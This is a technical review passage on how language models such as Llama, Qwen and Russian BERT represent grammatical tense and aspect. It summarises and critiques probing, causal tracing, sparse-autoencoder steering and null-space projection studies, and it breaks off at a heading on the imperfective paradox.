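In *TenseLoC*, the most detailed study of tense in a modern language model, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3.1 8B in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They extracted simple clauses from collections of parsed sentences and automatically put each verb into the past, present and future, for about 23,000 examples in total. One version of the data has no time adverbs, as in "We lacked sufficient information", and the other adds "Yesterday", "Usually" or "Tomorrow" at the front. The version without adverbs is more useful because a classifier can't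 identify the tense from the adverb.

Linear probes on the main verb's token could recover tense from the early layers onwards. This is unsurprising for the English past, since "lacked" contains the past-tense ending. But "We lack" and "We will lack" have the same main verb, so a probe can distinguish present from future at "lack" only if attention has brought in information from "will".

When Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained a probe on one language and tested it on another, it worked best if both languages were in the same family, and performance peaked around layer 25 of 32. Transfer to Hindi and Thai was mostly poor. When they trained probes on seven languages and tested them on the eighth, only the past transferred well to the Romance languages, while accuracy on the present and future fell towards chance. The labels may not mean the same thing in every language. Thai verbs have no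 tense endings, and one of the words Thai uses to indicate the past is *láew*, "already", so a Thai "past" probe could be detecting a phase adverb.

A classifier can identify tense accurately without a language model. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) used word vectors, which are fixed for each word form regardless of the sentence. A linear classifier sorted Polish verbs into past, present and future with 99% accuracy, against 49% for always guessing the most common tense. However, apart from forms of "be", one-word futures in Polish come from perfective verbs, so a classifier that separates them from presents could be using either tense or aspect. For example, *pisze* ("is writing") is present and imperfective, while *napisze* ("will write") is future and perfective.

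### Causal tracing step by step

Tumurchuluun and colleagues applied causal tracing to test whether Llama uses the tense information that probes detect. This method damages a model's input, then repairs one internal state at a time to find which repair brings back the right answer. Their prompts contained a complete sentence, such as "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", followed by the same sentence cut off just before "ate", and the model had to supply the verb.

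1. In the clean run, they recorded the probability of "ate".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the words that carry tense before the first layer, so that the probability fell. In this example the model wrote "is" instead.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but replaced the activations at one place in the network with those from the clean run, and recorded the probability of "ate" again.

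The recovery at a layer is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. Suppose "ate" has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run. If restoring the attention output at layer 16 raises the probability to 0.4, the recovery at that layer is 0.3.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues repeated this with five prompts per tense and language and five noise samples, testing the attention output, two points in the feed-forward part and the whole layer's output. Recovery was highest for attention output around layer 16, across languages and tenses. The feed-forward activations had a smaller peak near layer 15. They suggest that tense information appears in the feed-forward part near layer 15, and that attention in layers 15 to 18 reads it and passes it on.

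The location is approximate because each repair covered a layer and its two neighbours. The paper also calls this part of the network "functionally necessary" for tense, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. Restoring a state shows that it is enough to bring back some of the answer. Showing that the model needs that state would require removing it from an otherwise intact run.

### Copying a verb or choosing its tense

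A bigger problem is that the prompt already contains the answer. The model can match "the mat and she" to its earlier occurrence and copy the next word, "ate". Transformers are good at this kind of copying and do it largely through attention, so we'd expect a peak in attention output even if layer 16 had nothing to do with tense.

The choice of measure makes this worse. The noise hides both the verb in the earlier sentence and its tense, and "is" differs from "ate" in both. A rise in the probability of "ate" could therefore mean that the model has recovered the past tense, the idea of eating, or the exact word. Comparing "ate" with "eats" would at least hold the verb constant.

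Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, which contains the past sentence, then its present-tense version, then the unfinished past sentence. The model normally continues with "ate", and with "eats" after the noise. Copying alone isn't enough here, because the model has to choose between two forms of one verb. But it could still choose by matching the exact word "relaxed" to its earlier occurrence, without representing the past as such.

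In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained on English and Chinese, on 62 verbs. The English prompts had the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", so the model had to produce "walked" when the prompt contained only "walk". They also used the same sentences in Chinese, where the verb doesn't change.

They found that separate attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in a layer, handled the two parts of the task. Three heads in layer 21 promoted the verb's various forms and related words, and mattered in both languages. Two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense words in general, such as "was" and "were", whatever the verb. One of these two was often active in English but not in Chinese.

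Ablating the layer-19 heads barely changed the rank of the correct past-tense verb among the model's predictions. The corresponding present-tense verb rose by 83 places on average, often coming close to the past-tense verb, so these heads seem mainly to suppress the present. Ablating the copying heads in layer 21 lowered past forms by about 142 places and present forms by 221, and the top predictions were then mostly past-tense verbs unrelated to the correct one. In English, turning off the feed-forward parts of the last few layers reduced the model's accuracy in choosing between past and present from about 97% to 47%, no better than guessing. In Chinese, it barely changed how often the model's top prediction was correct.

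This is the best evidence that a transformer handles a verb's tense partly separately from which verb it is. It also supports the objection to the Llama result, because the probability of "ate" depends on both the tense and the verb. But the layer-19 heads also promoted Chinese verbs followed by *le*, the marker of completed action. The heads could represent "past", "completed" or a mixture, and "Yesterday I also walked" can't distinguish these because the walk is both past and completed.

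### Steering tense with sparse features

Tumurchuluun and colleagues next looked for sparse autoencoder features at layers 15 and 16. They kept features whose vectors resembled the model's input vectors for particular tokens and whose activation helped a classifier predict tense. The resulting features aligned with "did", "does" and "will", partly because they were selected for similarity to tokens. When the researchers compared features with the model's output vectors instead, the closest words included "yesterday", "earlier", "tomorrow" and "soon", which indicate when something happens but don't mark grammatical tense.

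The features with clear matches came from LLaMA Scope, an existing set of autoencoders trained mostly on English, and also weren't used for steering. Passing the model's activations through LLaMA Scope, without amplifying any features, reduced accuracy on past-tense items from 81% to 13%. For steering, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used autoencoders they had trained on Wikipedia text in seven languages. These disturbed the model much less, but their features aligned more weakly with tense words.

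The steering test was multiple choice, with 500 items per tense. A typical item was "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark", and the model had to answer with a letter. The researchers used 30 practice items per tense to choose features and strengths, then multiplied the chosen features' activations by a factor. The table gives English accuracy for some of the settings with a factor of 5.

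| Features amplified | Past items | Present items | Future items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| Past, layer 15 | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| Present, layers 15 and 16 | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| Future, layer 15 | 83% | 38% | 87% |
| Future, layers 15 and 16 | 76% | 48% | 82% |

The largest gain for the intended tense was 11 percentage points, for both the present and the future. Accuracy on present items started at 39%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, and its gain came with a 9-point loss on past items.

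The results for the past features are hard to reconcile with the idea that they represent the past. If amplifying them pushed the model towards past-tense verbs, it should have done worse on items that require the future. Instead, it did 9 points better on those and only 3 points better on past items. The feature lists help explain this, because at both layers the "future" set contains every feature in the "past" and "present" sets.

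Each item also contained a time cue such as "Yesterday", so the features could help the model match the cue to the right option without favouring any tense. A better test would amplify the past features on an item that begins with "Tomorrow" and check whether the model switches to "barked". Tumurchuluun and colleagues state that their effects persist without time adverbs. That is true for the probes and the tracing prompts, but the multiple-choice results can't support it.

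Setting the features to zero changed accuracy by at most 3 points. The researchers suggest that other features compensate, which is plausible, but the result would be the same if the model hardly used these features. Ablations that have little effect are generally hard to interpret for this reason.

In German, amplifying the features chosen on English items raised accuracy from 63% to 68% for the past and from 60% to 72% for the present, although the autoencoders' training text included no German. Amplifying them never helped with the German future.

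All of these sentences use simple tenses. In "We lacked information", the event and the reference time both precede the moment of speech, so the data can't show which of them the model tracks. Sentences with "has left" or "was leaving" would help distinguish them, but the data has none. Klerings and colleagues note that earlier causal work on tense mostly compared two tenses and changed a single token. Their own study varies tense and aspect together over longer outputs.

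### Tense features shared across languages

The partial transfer to German leaves open whether models store "past" once for all languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this in 23 languages with Llama-3-8B, whose training text is mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers trained it for those languages. For each language and each grammatical property, such as past tense or plural number, they trained a probe on the middle layer. They then estimated which sparse autoencoder features most influenced the probe and kept the top 32.

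Up to half of these features were the same across languages, depending on the property. Several past-tense features were influential in nearly all the languages with the relevant labels. When the researchers ablated the features that at least two languages shared, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so this small group accounted for most of the drop.

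These ablations show which features the probes rely on, but a probe isn't part of the model. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output, so their translation experiment is more important. They set a single tense feature to a multiple of its highest observed value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a translation from present to past tense or the reverse, and it seldom changed gender or number. It didn't always work, the strength needed tuning for each property and language, and strong settings sometimes produced nonsense.

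Brinkmann and colleagues measured success by whether their tense probe gave the steered translation a different label from the original one. They didn't check whether the feature also changed aspect, and their examples show why this matters. In French, *marche* ("walks") contrasts with *marchait* ("was walking" or "used to walk"), which is past and imperfective. In Turkish, *arıyor* ("is calling") contrasts with *aradı* ("called"), which changes both the tense and whether the call is in progress. A feature that works in both languages is more likely to represent past tense than completion, because *marchait* doesn't present the walk as complete. A simple check would be to record whether the steered model writes *marchait* or *a marché* ("walked").

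Newer cross-language studies have mostly looked at other parts of grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces the attention heads that make verbs agree with their subjects. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also covers agreement, and one of its Russian examples shows a possible problem for tense research. Russian past-tense verbs agree with the subject in gender, as in *khodil* ("he walked") and *khodila* ("she walked"), while present-tense verbs don't, so a unit that seems to represent the past in Russian might be responding to gender endings.

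### Tense and calendar time

A model can also represent an event's calendar date, which is different from tense. A date probe might predict 1815 from the activation at "the Battle of Waterloo", a phrase that has no verb and therefore no tense. When a sentence does have a tense, it may not match the date. "In 1815, Napoleon loses at Waterloo" uses the present tense for a past event, and a novel can begin "By 2150, the colony had failed", which uses a past tense for a future date. For both sentences, a date probe should predict the year and a tense probe should predict the tense of the verb.

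Tense and calendar dates are connected, because a model needs some idea of the present to know which dates are past. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) investigates this by testing whether models continue sentences about earlier years with past verbs, and sentences about the current year or later ones with present or future verbs. In all six models tested, the predicted verbs shifted coherently from past forms to present and future forms as the year got later. The researchers added up the probabilities of many verbs and left out those such as "hit", whose past and present look the same. (Their description puts "appeared" in the present-and-future group, which is probably a slip.) The result shows that calendar information affects the choice of tense, but not that the same unit carries both.

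"Temporal" features can be even less related to grammar. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 3 models to reduce look-ahead bias, where a model asked to forecast from a past date uses information from after that date. A feature for this could be equally active on "The bank raised rates" and "The bank will raise rates", since it would track whether the outcome was known by the forecast date.

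## How models represent ongoing and completed events in verb forms

English marks aspect with auxiliary verbs and endings, as in "is leaving" and "has left", while Russian speakers usually choose between two verbs. Researchers have looked for aspect inside language models in both languages, and have altered the models' activations to see whether the verb forms changed. The results seem to conflict. Klerings and colleagues could identify the aspect of an English sentence before the model's first layer had processed it, but Katinskaia and Yangarber (2024), in *Probing the Category of Verbal Aspect in Transformer Language Models*, found that Russian models distinguish the aspects mostly in their final layers.

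### Reading aspect from English sentences

Klerings and colleagues needed sentences that each contained a single, clear verb form. They took 692 from a collection of annotated English text, but most of these were in the simple aspect, and some of the twelve verb forms had fewer than ten examples. They used GPT-4o to generate more sentences for the rare forms, which brought the total to 1,543. After balancing the classes, they had 348 training sentences per tense and 261 per aspect. They tested on 281 sentences from a separate benchmark.

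Their probe received one vector per sentence. To compute it, they added the residual-stream vectors of all *N* tokens and divided by √*N*, so that long sentences wouldn't get much larger vectors than short ones. At the best layer, the probe's F1 score was 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models. For all twelve combinations of tense and aspect, it was 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

These scores are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because the probes for tense and aspect already scored above 0.9 at the embedding layer. At that layer, no information has moved between positions, so adding up the vectors amounts to counting words, and "She was leaving" has the same sum as "leaving was she". Even so, word counts are nearly enough to identify aspect in English.

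| Aspect | Form of "have" present | "-ing" present |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ("left") | no | no |
| Progressive ("was leaving") | no | yes |
| Perfect ("had left") | yes | no |
| Perfect progressive ("had been leaving") | yes | yes |

A linear probe needs only these two clues to separate all four classes. The clues would be misleading in some sentences, such as "She has a car", which contains "has" but is in the simple aspect. Scores rose with depth, most of all for the twelve combinations, so the later layers help. A baseline that only counts words would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the model's own processing.

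Klerings and colleagues also trained probes on the vector of the last token alone, which is often a full stop. That vector can contain the sentence's aspect only if attention has carried it there. These probes worked best in the earlier middle layers and did only slightly worse than the original ones, so the model does carry information about aspect forward from the verb.

### A direction for each aspect

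To find directions they could steer with, Klerings and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the directions that best identify a class. Let *m* be the average activation for one class, such as progressive sentences, and let *C* be the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within that class. The direction is

*d* = *C*⁺*m* / ‖*C*⁺*m*‖

where *C*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *C* (a version of the inverse that exists even when *C* has no ordinary inverse) and the division gives *d* a length of one. Multiplying by *C*⁺ reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot within the class.

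Suppose activations have two dimensions, the class average *m* is (2, 2), and the variance within the class is 4 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. Then *C*⁺*m* is (0.5, 2), and *d* is about (0.24, 0.97). Although *m* is equally large in both dimensions, *d* points mostly along the second, where the class varies less. The method also multiplies *d* by *d · m*, which is about 2.4 here, to record how strongly the class shows up along *d*.

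When the researchers projected Qwen's activations onto the differences between these vectors, the four aspects formed four clusters. Differences between the aspects accounted for about 70% of the variance in the projection. However, the activations came from the embedding layer, so the clusters show how the vectors for "have" and "-ing" add up, not what later layers compute from them.

They next compared the tense contrast (the future vector minus the past vector) with the aspect contrast (the progressive vector minus the perfect vector). In Llama, the cosine between the two was 0.02, where 0 means they are perpendicular and 1 means they point the same way. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. We'd expect any two unrelated directions to be nearly perpendicular, so this result doesn't by itself indicate that the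 model has organised its grammar neatly. It does make it unlikely that the progressive direction is the same as the past or future direction.

A single cosine also can't represent the whole relation between tense and aspect. Klerings and colleagues found that past, present and future have roughly perpendicular vectors, which is inconsistent with their statement that all contrasts between tenses lie along a single line. With perpendicular vectors of equal length, "future minus past" and "present minus past" have a cosine of 0.5. The averages over all pairs of contrasts are a better guide. They were 0.045 for Llama and 0.118 for Qwen, so tense and aspect overlap a little more in Qwen, but not much in either model.

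### Steering towards an aspect

Klerings and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what the models write. At one layer, they added the direction for the target form to the vector at the last position, and repeated this for every new token. They used three tasks. In the first, the prompt asked for a sentence. In the repetition task, the model saw two sentences, each followed by a copy, and had to copy a third. In the "temporal translation" task, the examples changed one form into another, such as "I have been walking" into "I have walked", and the model had to do the same to a new sentence.

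A steering attempt counted as effective if the output had the target form, contained a verb and didn't repeat itself too much. On free sentences, steering tense was effective 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen, while steering aspect was effective 66% of the time in Llama and 51% in Qwen. In the other two tasks, where the examples in the prompt favour a different form, the best result was 73% (tense in Qwen) and the worst was 18% (aspect in both models).

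Aspect may be harder to steer than tense because expressing it often takes several tokens. Turning "is leaving" into "was leaving" changes one word, while turning "left" into "had been leaving" requires "had", "been" and "-ing" in the right order. When the researchers steered aspect in Qwen, the quality of its freely generated sentences also collapsed.

These are all best-case figures, because the researchers tried every layer with many strengths and reported the combination that worked best. The figures for free sentences may also include some that already had the target form before steering. The researchers excluded such items in the two tasks with examples, but they don't describe doing so for free sentences. One of their examples of steering towards the past starts from "The sun was setting over the ocean", which is already in the past tense.

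When steering worked well, it changed only the verb. Qwen's "He has earned a six figure salary" became "He is earning a six figure salary". In other cases the content changed too. In a repetition task, steering Llama towards the past turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense and keeps the perfect but means something different. Free sentences changed the most. Steering towards the present turned a sentence about the sun shining into one about a 25-year-old student. On a score of similarity between steered and unsteered text, free sentences averaged 0.56, repetitions 0.69 and translations 0.77.

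### Did steering aspect also change tense?

Klerings and colleagues report that "selectivity" was below 50% on average, and conclude that steering one property often affects the other. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because it mixes side effects with failures to steer. Selectivity is the share of all test items where steering was effective and the other property stayed the same, so it can never be higher than efficacy. If steering aspect works on 18 items out of 100 and leaves tense unchanged in all 18, selectivity is only 18%. Dividing selectivity by efficacy would show how often successful steering leaves the other property unchanged, which is 100% in this example.

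To measure whether steering worked, the researchers ran the steered text through the model again without steering and classified it with their own probe. The second run makes the test fairer, because the added vector is gone and only its effect on the words remains. But the probe was trained on sentences with one verb, and the models often wrote longer ones. In one steered sentence, the sun "was shining" while "casting a warm glow" over a couple who "exchanged their vows". That sentence has no single aspect, and a probe that sums over all tokens will count the "-ing" of "casting" along with the rest. The paper's examples of steering towards the future include "I'm going to the store to buy some milk", whose verb form is present progressive. A second check by a grammatical parser or human annotators would have been useful.

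The researchers also tested when to steer, using three examples per task and two tenses. Llama's normal output was "It is snowing". Adding the past direction at "It", just before the verb, gave "It was snowing". Adding it at "is" had no effect, because the vector at "It" determines the next word and the model has already written the present tense by the time it processes "is". Steering for too long caused drift, with outputs that began "It was a day". Klerings and colleagues didn't repeat this test for aspect. The result may differ there because the choice between "was leaving" and "was left" comes after "was", in the middle of the verb phrase.

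### Choosing a hidden verb in Russian

Katinskaia and Yangarber hid the verb and tested which aspect the model would put in the gap. They used Russian versions of BERT and RoBERTa, older transformers trained to fill in hidden words. Unlike text generators, these models can use the words on both sides of a gap.

Some Russian contexts allow only one aspect. "Wind always blew on the coast" requires the imperfective *dul*, and "suddenly the wind blew sharply" requires the perfective *dunul*. The researchers collected 750 such contexts, half requiring each aspect. They also collected 496 contexts where native speakers accepted both forms. Many of these came from exercises in which learners of Russian had correctly used an aspect other than the expected one.

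One of these contexts contains *uzhe*, the Russian word for "already". The Russian for "I already rang the clinic and called the doctor" can use either the perfective *pozvonil* or the imperfective *zvonil*, with a slight difference in meaning. We'd expect this if "already" indicates only that a state is new and does not determine the verb's aspect.

They measured the model's preference in two ways.

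- **Iterative masking** compares the two forms of one verb. BERT splits many Russian verbs into pieces, so the researchers revealed the pieces one at a time, recorded the probability of each, and took the average.
- **Aspect inference** leaves one gap and looks at the 12,000 most likely tokens. It adds up the probabilities of all complete perfective verbs and compares the total with that for imperfective verbs.

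Averaging can score a long verb above a shorter one that is more likely as a whole. If the long verb's two pieces have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.9, their average is 0.46, which is higher than a one-piece verb's probability of 0.1. Aspect inference avoids this bias by counting only verbs that BERT doesn't split. Both methods gave similar results for BERT, so the bias probably didn't matter much.

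To see how the preference develops, the researchers removed layers from the top of the network one at a time, so that the model had to predict from an earlier layer. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, predictions for both aspects improved after layer 15. In the last eight layers, iterative masking gave 85 to 88% accuracy on contexts that allow only one aspect, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa did much worse on iterative masking and began to distinguish the aspects only after layer 18.

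Testing both aspects mattered because, in the earliest layers, the few complete verbs that BERT predicted were mostly imperfective, whatever the context. A test with only imperfective contexts would have made BERT look successful. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian grammar benchmark, has this weakness. For its aspect items, it takes sentences with an imperfective verb and a cue such as *dolgo* ("for a long time"), and replaces the verb with its perfective partner to make the wrong version. The imperfective is always correct, so a model that favours imperfective verbs everywhere would score well.

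### Iterative null-space projection

Katinskaia and Yangarber then asked whether BERT's choice depends on boundedness, that is, on whether the context presents the action as reaching a limit. First they had to find where the model represents this. They used iterative null-space projection, which finds a whole set of directions:

1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish bounded from unbounded contexts, and keep its weight vector *w*₁, scaled to length one.
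2. Replace every activation *h* with *h* − (*h · w*₁)*w*₁. This removes everything the classifier could use. (The null space of *w*₁ is the set of vectors whose dot product with *w*₁ is zero, and all activations now lie in it.)
3. Train a second classifier on what remains. Its weight vector *w*₂ is perpendicular to *w*₁. Remove that component as well.
4. Continue until there are enough directions. The researchers used 20 for BERT-large.

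The repetition is useful because a model can represent the same property in several places, so a new classifier may still find it after one direction is removed.

An ablation would stop here and run the model without these 20 components. Katinskaia and Yangarber left that experiment out of their paper. Instead they pushed the activation towards one side or the other, using a method from 2021 by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues called AlterRep. If *h*₀ is the activation without the 20 components, the two altered versions are

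*h*⁺ = *h*₀ + α Σ |*h · wᵢ*| *wᵢ*  (towards bounded)

*h*⁻ = *h*₀ − α Σ |*h · wᵢ*| *wᵢ*  (towards unbounded)

with α = 4. For example, if *h · w*₁ is −0.5, the activation is slightly on the unbounded side. The first version changes this value to +2 and the second changes it to −2. Each push therefore sets the side and makes the value four times as large, whatever the context originally indicated.

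The researchers used cues in the text to automatically collect 8,160 training sentences with bounded actions and 8,160 with unbounded actions. Cues for bounded actions included "suddenly", "in five minutes" and "forgot to", while those for unbounded actions included "always", "every evening" and "began to". The researchers hid the verb and trained the classifiers on BERT's vectors for the cue words, but applied the pushes at the position of the hidden verb.

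### Opposite effects on the two aspects

The pushes had the effects that Russian grammar predicts. The table shows the largest change in accuracy, in percentage points. In contexts where both aspects fit, "accuracy" means agreement with the form in the original text.

| Push | Aspect of the original verb | Only one aspect fits | Both aspects fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards unbounded | Imperfective | +10.3 | +21 |
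| Towards unbounded | Perfective | −18.3 | −26 |
| Towards bounded | Imperfective | −11.7 | −17 |
| Towards bounded | Perfective | +5.5 | +11 |

The effects were larger in contexts where both aspects fit. Almost none of those contexts contained a cue word, so there was little evidence to counteract the push. But BERT can't be using only cue words, because among the contexts that allow only one aspect, 70% of those it got right had no cue from the researchers' list either.

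As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random subspaces. The changes were smaller and didn't follow this pattern, so the result isn't due to general damage. The control is somewhat weak because the size of a push depends on the dot product *h · w*, which may be smaller for random directions than for a classifier's directions. Random pushes of the same size would have been a stricter comparison.

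A second control tested whether the boundedness push also affects grammatical number, for example whether BERT predicts a singular or a plural verb. The push had no significant effect on number at any layer, which rules out the possibility that it disrupts verb endings in general.

Tense would have been a harder test, because every present-tense verb in Russian is imperfective. Aspect inference adds up all the imperfective verbs, including present-tense ones, so an intervention that only favoured the present would seem to favour the imperfective. The researchers didn't use tense as a control, but their other method, iterative masking, largely solves the problem. It compares two forms with the same tense, such as *poluchila* and *poluchala* (both past-tense forms of "received"), so a preference for the present favours neither. With that method, accuracy in the last layers changed in the same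 directions, by 2 to 18 points. This is the best evidence from either study that an intervention can change aspect while tense stays fixed.

### What the Russian directions represent

It is less certain that these directions represent boundedness. The list of unbounded cues includes verbs that mean "finish" and "stop" as well as "begin" and "continue", because Russian requires an imperfective infinitive after all of them. The training data therefore label "reading" in "finished reading" as unbounded, even though the reading has reached a limit. For part of the data, the label means only "this context requires the imperfective". Pushing BERT towards such contexts would probably produce more imperfective verbs whether or not it represents an action as having reached its limit.

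The list of bounded cues also includes *uzhe* ("already"), along with the words for "suddenly" and "finally", even though the researchers' example with *uzhe* accepts either aspect. They probably included it because it often occurs with perfective verbs. Some of the vectors that define "bounded" are therefore vectors for *uzhe*, so the 20 directions may contain information about phases as well as limits. Repeating the experiment without *uzhe* and the verbs for "finish" and "stop" would show how much the results depend on them. Another test could apply the pushes to sentences such as the one about the clinic, with and without *uzhe*.

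### Why one study finds aspect early and the other late

The two studies gave their models different problems.

| | English (Llama, Qwen) | Russian (BERT-large) |
|---|---|---|
| The verb | Visible | Hidden |
| How the researchers measured aspect | A trained probe on the whole sentence | The model's own predictions for the gap |
| Where they could detect it | From the embedding layer | Mostly after layer 15 of 24 |
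| Where interventions worked best | Layers 14 to 19 of 32 in Llama | After layer 20 of 24 |

In "She was leaving", the verb form marks the event as ongoing, and a probe can detect this before the model's layers process the sentence. When the verb is hidden, the model has to infer the missing form from "always", "in five minutes" or the surrounding story, which takes several layers of attention and processing.

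Language alone doesn't explain the difference. Polish has an aspect system similar to Russian's, and *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* reports that a classifier can reliably predict a verb's aspect from its word vector, which involves no layers. So Slavic aspect is also easy to detect early if the verb is visible.

The English results also suggest that, within a single model, researchers can first read a form at one layer but best change it at another. Probes could read aspect at Llama's embedding layer, but steering it worked best in layers 14 to 19. For tense, steering worked best in layers 11 to 13, at lower strengths. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the best layers for steering both were between 20 and 24.

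The methods may explain part of the contrast. When the researchers removed BERT's top layers, the part of the model that turns vectors into words had to use a layer it was never trained on. Aspect could be present at layer 10 in a form that this part can't use. Early interventions have a similar problem because they change only the vector at the gap, and later layers can draw on "always" again and undo the change. Changes at late layers are the least likely to be undone, but those aren't necessarily the layers where the model determines aspect.

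Another experiment on Russian fits this explanation. Katinskaia and Yangarber trained BERT further to label hidden verbs as perfective or imperfective. Retraining only the last five layers worked slightly better than retraining all of them. But retraining just the last layer worked almost as well, with scores of 86 and 87 for the two aspects, compared with 88.5 and 88. Most of the necessary information must therefore be available before the last layer.

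A broader study of Qwen3, *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, found a comparable order. It measured how well each neuron separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences. The scores peaked in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in middle to late layers for phenomena that combine syntax with meaning. Its two data sets have no items about ongoing and completed events, so the comparison with aspect is only an analogy.

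*Scanning Machine Brains*, a blog post, examines a related distinction between states such as "know" and actions such as "run". Its author trained 525 probes on BERT-large to tell the two apart, one for each combination of 25 layers and 21 positions around the verb. The middle layers gave the best results, and the token just before the verb was often more informative than the token after it. The author suggests that the model stores part of the meaning in that preceding token. However, the probe may simply be recognising the word itself, since it is often "is" or "was" and English rarely uses the progressive with states. In some runs, the probe at that position did well even at the input layer, where only the word itself is available. The author used no control tasks, which test how much a probe can learn by memorising.

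Running both tests on one model would be the best way to settle the question. For Russian BERT, that means training a probe at each layer on sentences with the verb visible, then again with the verb hidden. If probing succeeds at layer 0 when the verb is visible but only after about layer 12 when it is hidden, the task explains the difference.

### Aspect neurons across languages

Neither study looked at individual neurons. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, did so for 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages, including aspect. (Katinskaia and Yangarber describe the encoding of aspect in transformers as unstudied before their own work, which overlooks this study. It also overlooks *About Time*, which tested whether transformers capture telicity and duration in English and French. In the same year as the Russian study, Li, Chersoni and Hsu (2024),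 in *Investigating Aspect Features in Contextualized Embeddings with Semantic Scales and Distributional Similarity*, examined similar properties in BERT and GPT-2.)

Stańczak and colleagues studied three multilingual BERT-type models, using "neuron" to mean one dimension of the last layer's vector. For each language and category, they trained a probe that could work with any subset of dimensions, then picked the 50 most informative dimensions step by step. No verb appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising verbs. They then counted how many of the 50 dimensions two languages had in common. With 768 dimensions, two random sets of 50 share about three. The table shows how many pairs of languages shared significantly more than chance.

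| Category | Language pairs | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Aspect | 153 | 3% | 10% | 9% |

Aspect neurons are therefore mostly specific to one language, more so than tense neurons and far more so than number neurons. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that categories with more possible values are harder to align. Another reason may be that "aspect" means different things in different languages. Russian uses the imperfective for ongoing events, as English uses the progressive, but also for habits and for actions such as the call to the clinic. A model that represented both forms with the same neurons would make mistakes in some sentences.

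The study covers only the last layer, where these models prepare to predict words in a particular language, and the middle layers may share more across languages. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers didn't switch off any of the neurons.

An individual language may also have no small set of neurons that encodes aspect. In a two-dimensional map of Polish word vectors, perfective and imperfective verbs overlap widely, and the clearest perfective group consists of future-tense verbs. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* concludes that aspect is spread over many dimensions. The map isn't good evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. Maps of this kind place each word near the words with the most similar vectors, which for a verb are mostly words with similar meanings. A single direction in the original vectors could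 therefore separate the aspects perfectly without being visible on the map.

### Chinese aspect words

Mandarin marks aspect with separate words, so it would be a good test of whether a model represents completion itself. No published experiment seems to have located a unit for *le*, *guo*, *zhe* or *zhengzai* and intervened on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists features of Llama 3.2 1B that are specific to Chinese. Thirteen of these, between layers 2 and 14, have none of the four words among the ten tokens they promote most. This is weak evidence, because the study selected features for being specific to Chinese, not for aspect.

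Recent work on Chinese aspect has tested models' answers rather than their internal processes. *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (Jhang, 2026) compared *le* alone with *le* plus a resultative complement, a word after the verb that shows the action achieved its result. In the Chinese for "reached the balloon", for instance, the verb means stretching out a hand, and only the complement *dao* makes clear that the hand got there. Jhang described an event to Qwen3-8B, with or without an interruption, and asked how likely a statement about the event was.

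Qwen3-8B rated statements with bare *le* about 22 percentage points higher than statements with a complement for uninterrupted events with a built-in endpoint, and 88 points higher for interrupted activities without an endpoint. The model therefore treats *le* as a claim that something happened and the complement as a stronger claim that it was completed. But the difference depended on the form of the question. When the model had to reason before answering "true", "false" or "unknown", it gave different answers in only 4 of 32 pairs of uninterrupted activities, too few for a firm conclusion.

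Zhang and colleagues found attention heads that promote both English past-tense verbs and Chinese verbs followed by *le*. If *le* alone indicates only that an event took place, these heads may not represent completion. Researchers could test this directly by measuring whether the heads also promote complements such as *dao*, and whether ablating the heads changes the model's answers about whether an event was completed or only about whether it occurred.

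Other studies suggest that models rely on such markers without always interpreting them correctly. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) had models label the parts of children's-style picture stories, such as goals, attempts and outcomes. The models labelled outcomes consistently, helped by *le* and resultative complements. However, one model labelled a sentence about reaching a balloon as both an "attempt" and an "outcome", although the sentence contains both markers and only "outcome" was correct. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) likewise reports that models have difficulty with inferences from the perfect in Chinese and Japanese.

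## Whether models infer that an ongoing event was completed

A model can use "was building" correctly and still wrongly infer from "a carpenter was building a gazebo" that the gazebo was finished. Experiments on verb forms mostly measure which form a model detects or chooses, but understanding a text also requires working out what the form implies. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, found that small open models usually infer that such events were completed.

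### The imperfective paradox

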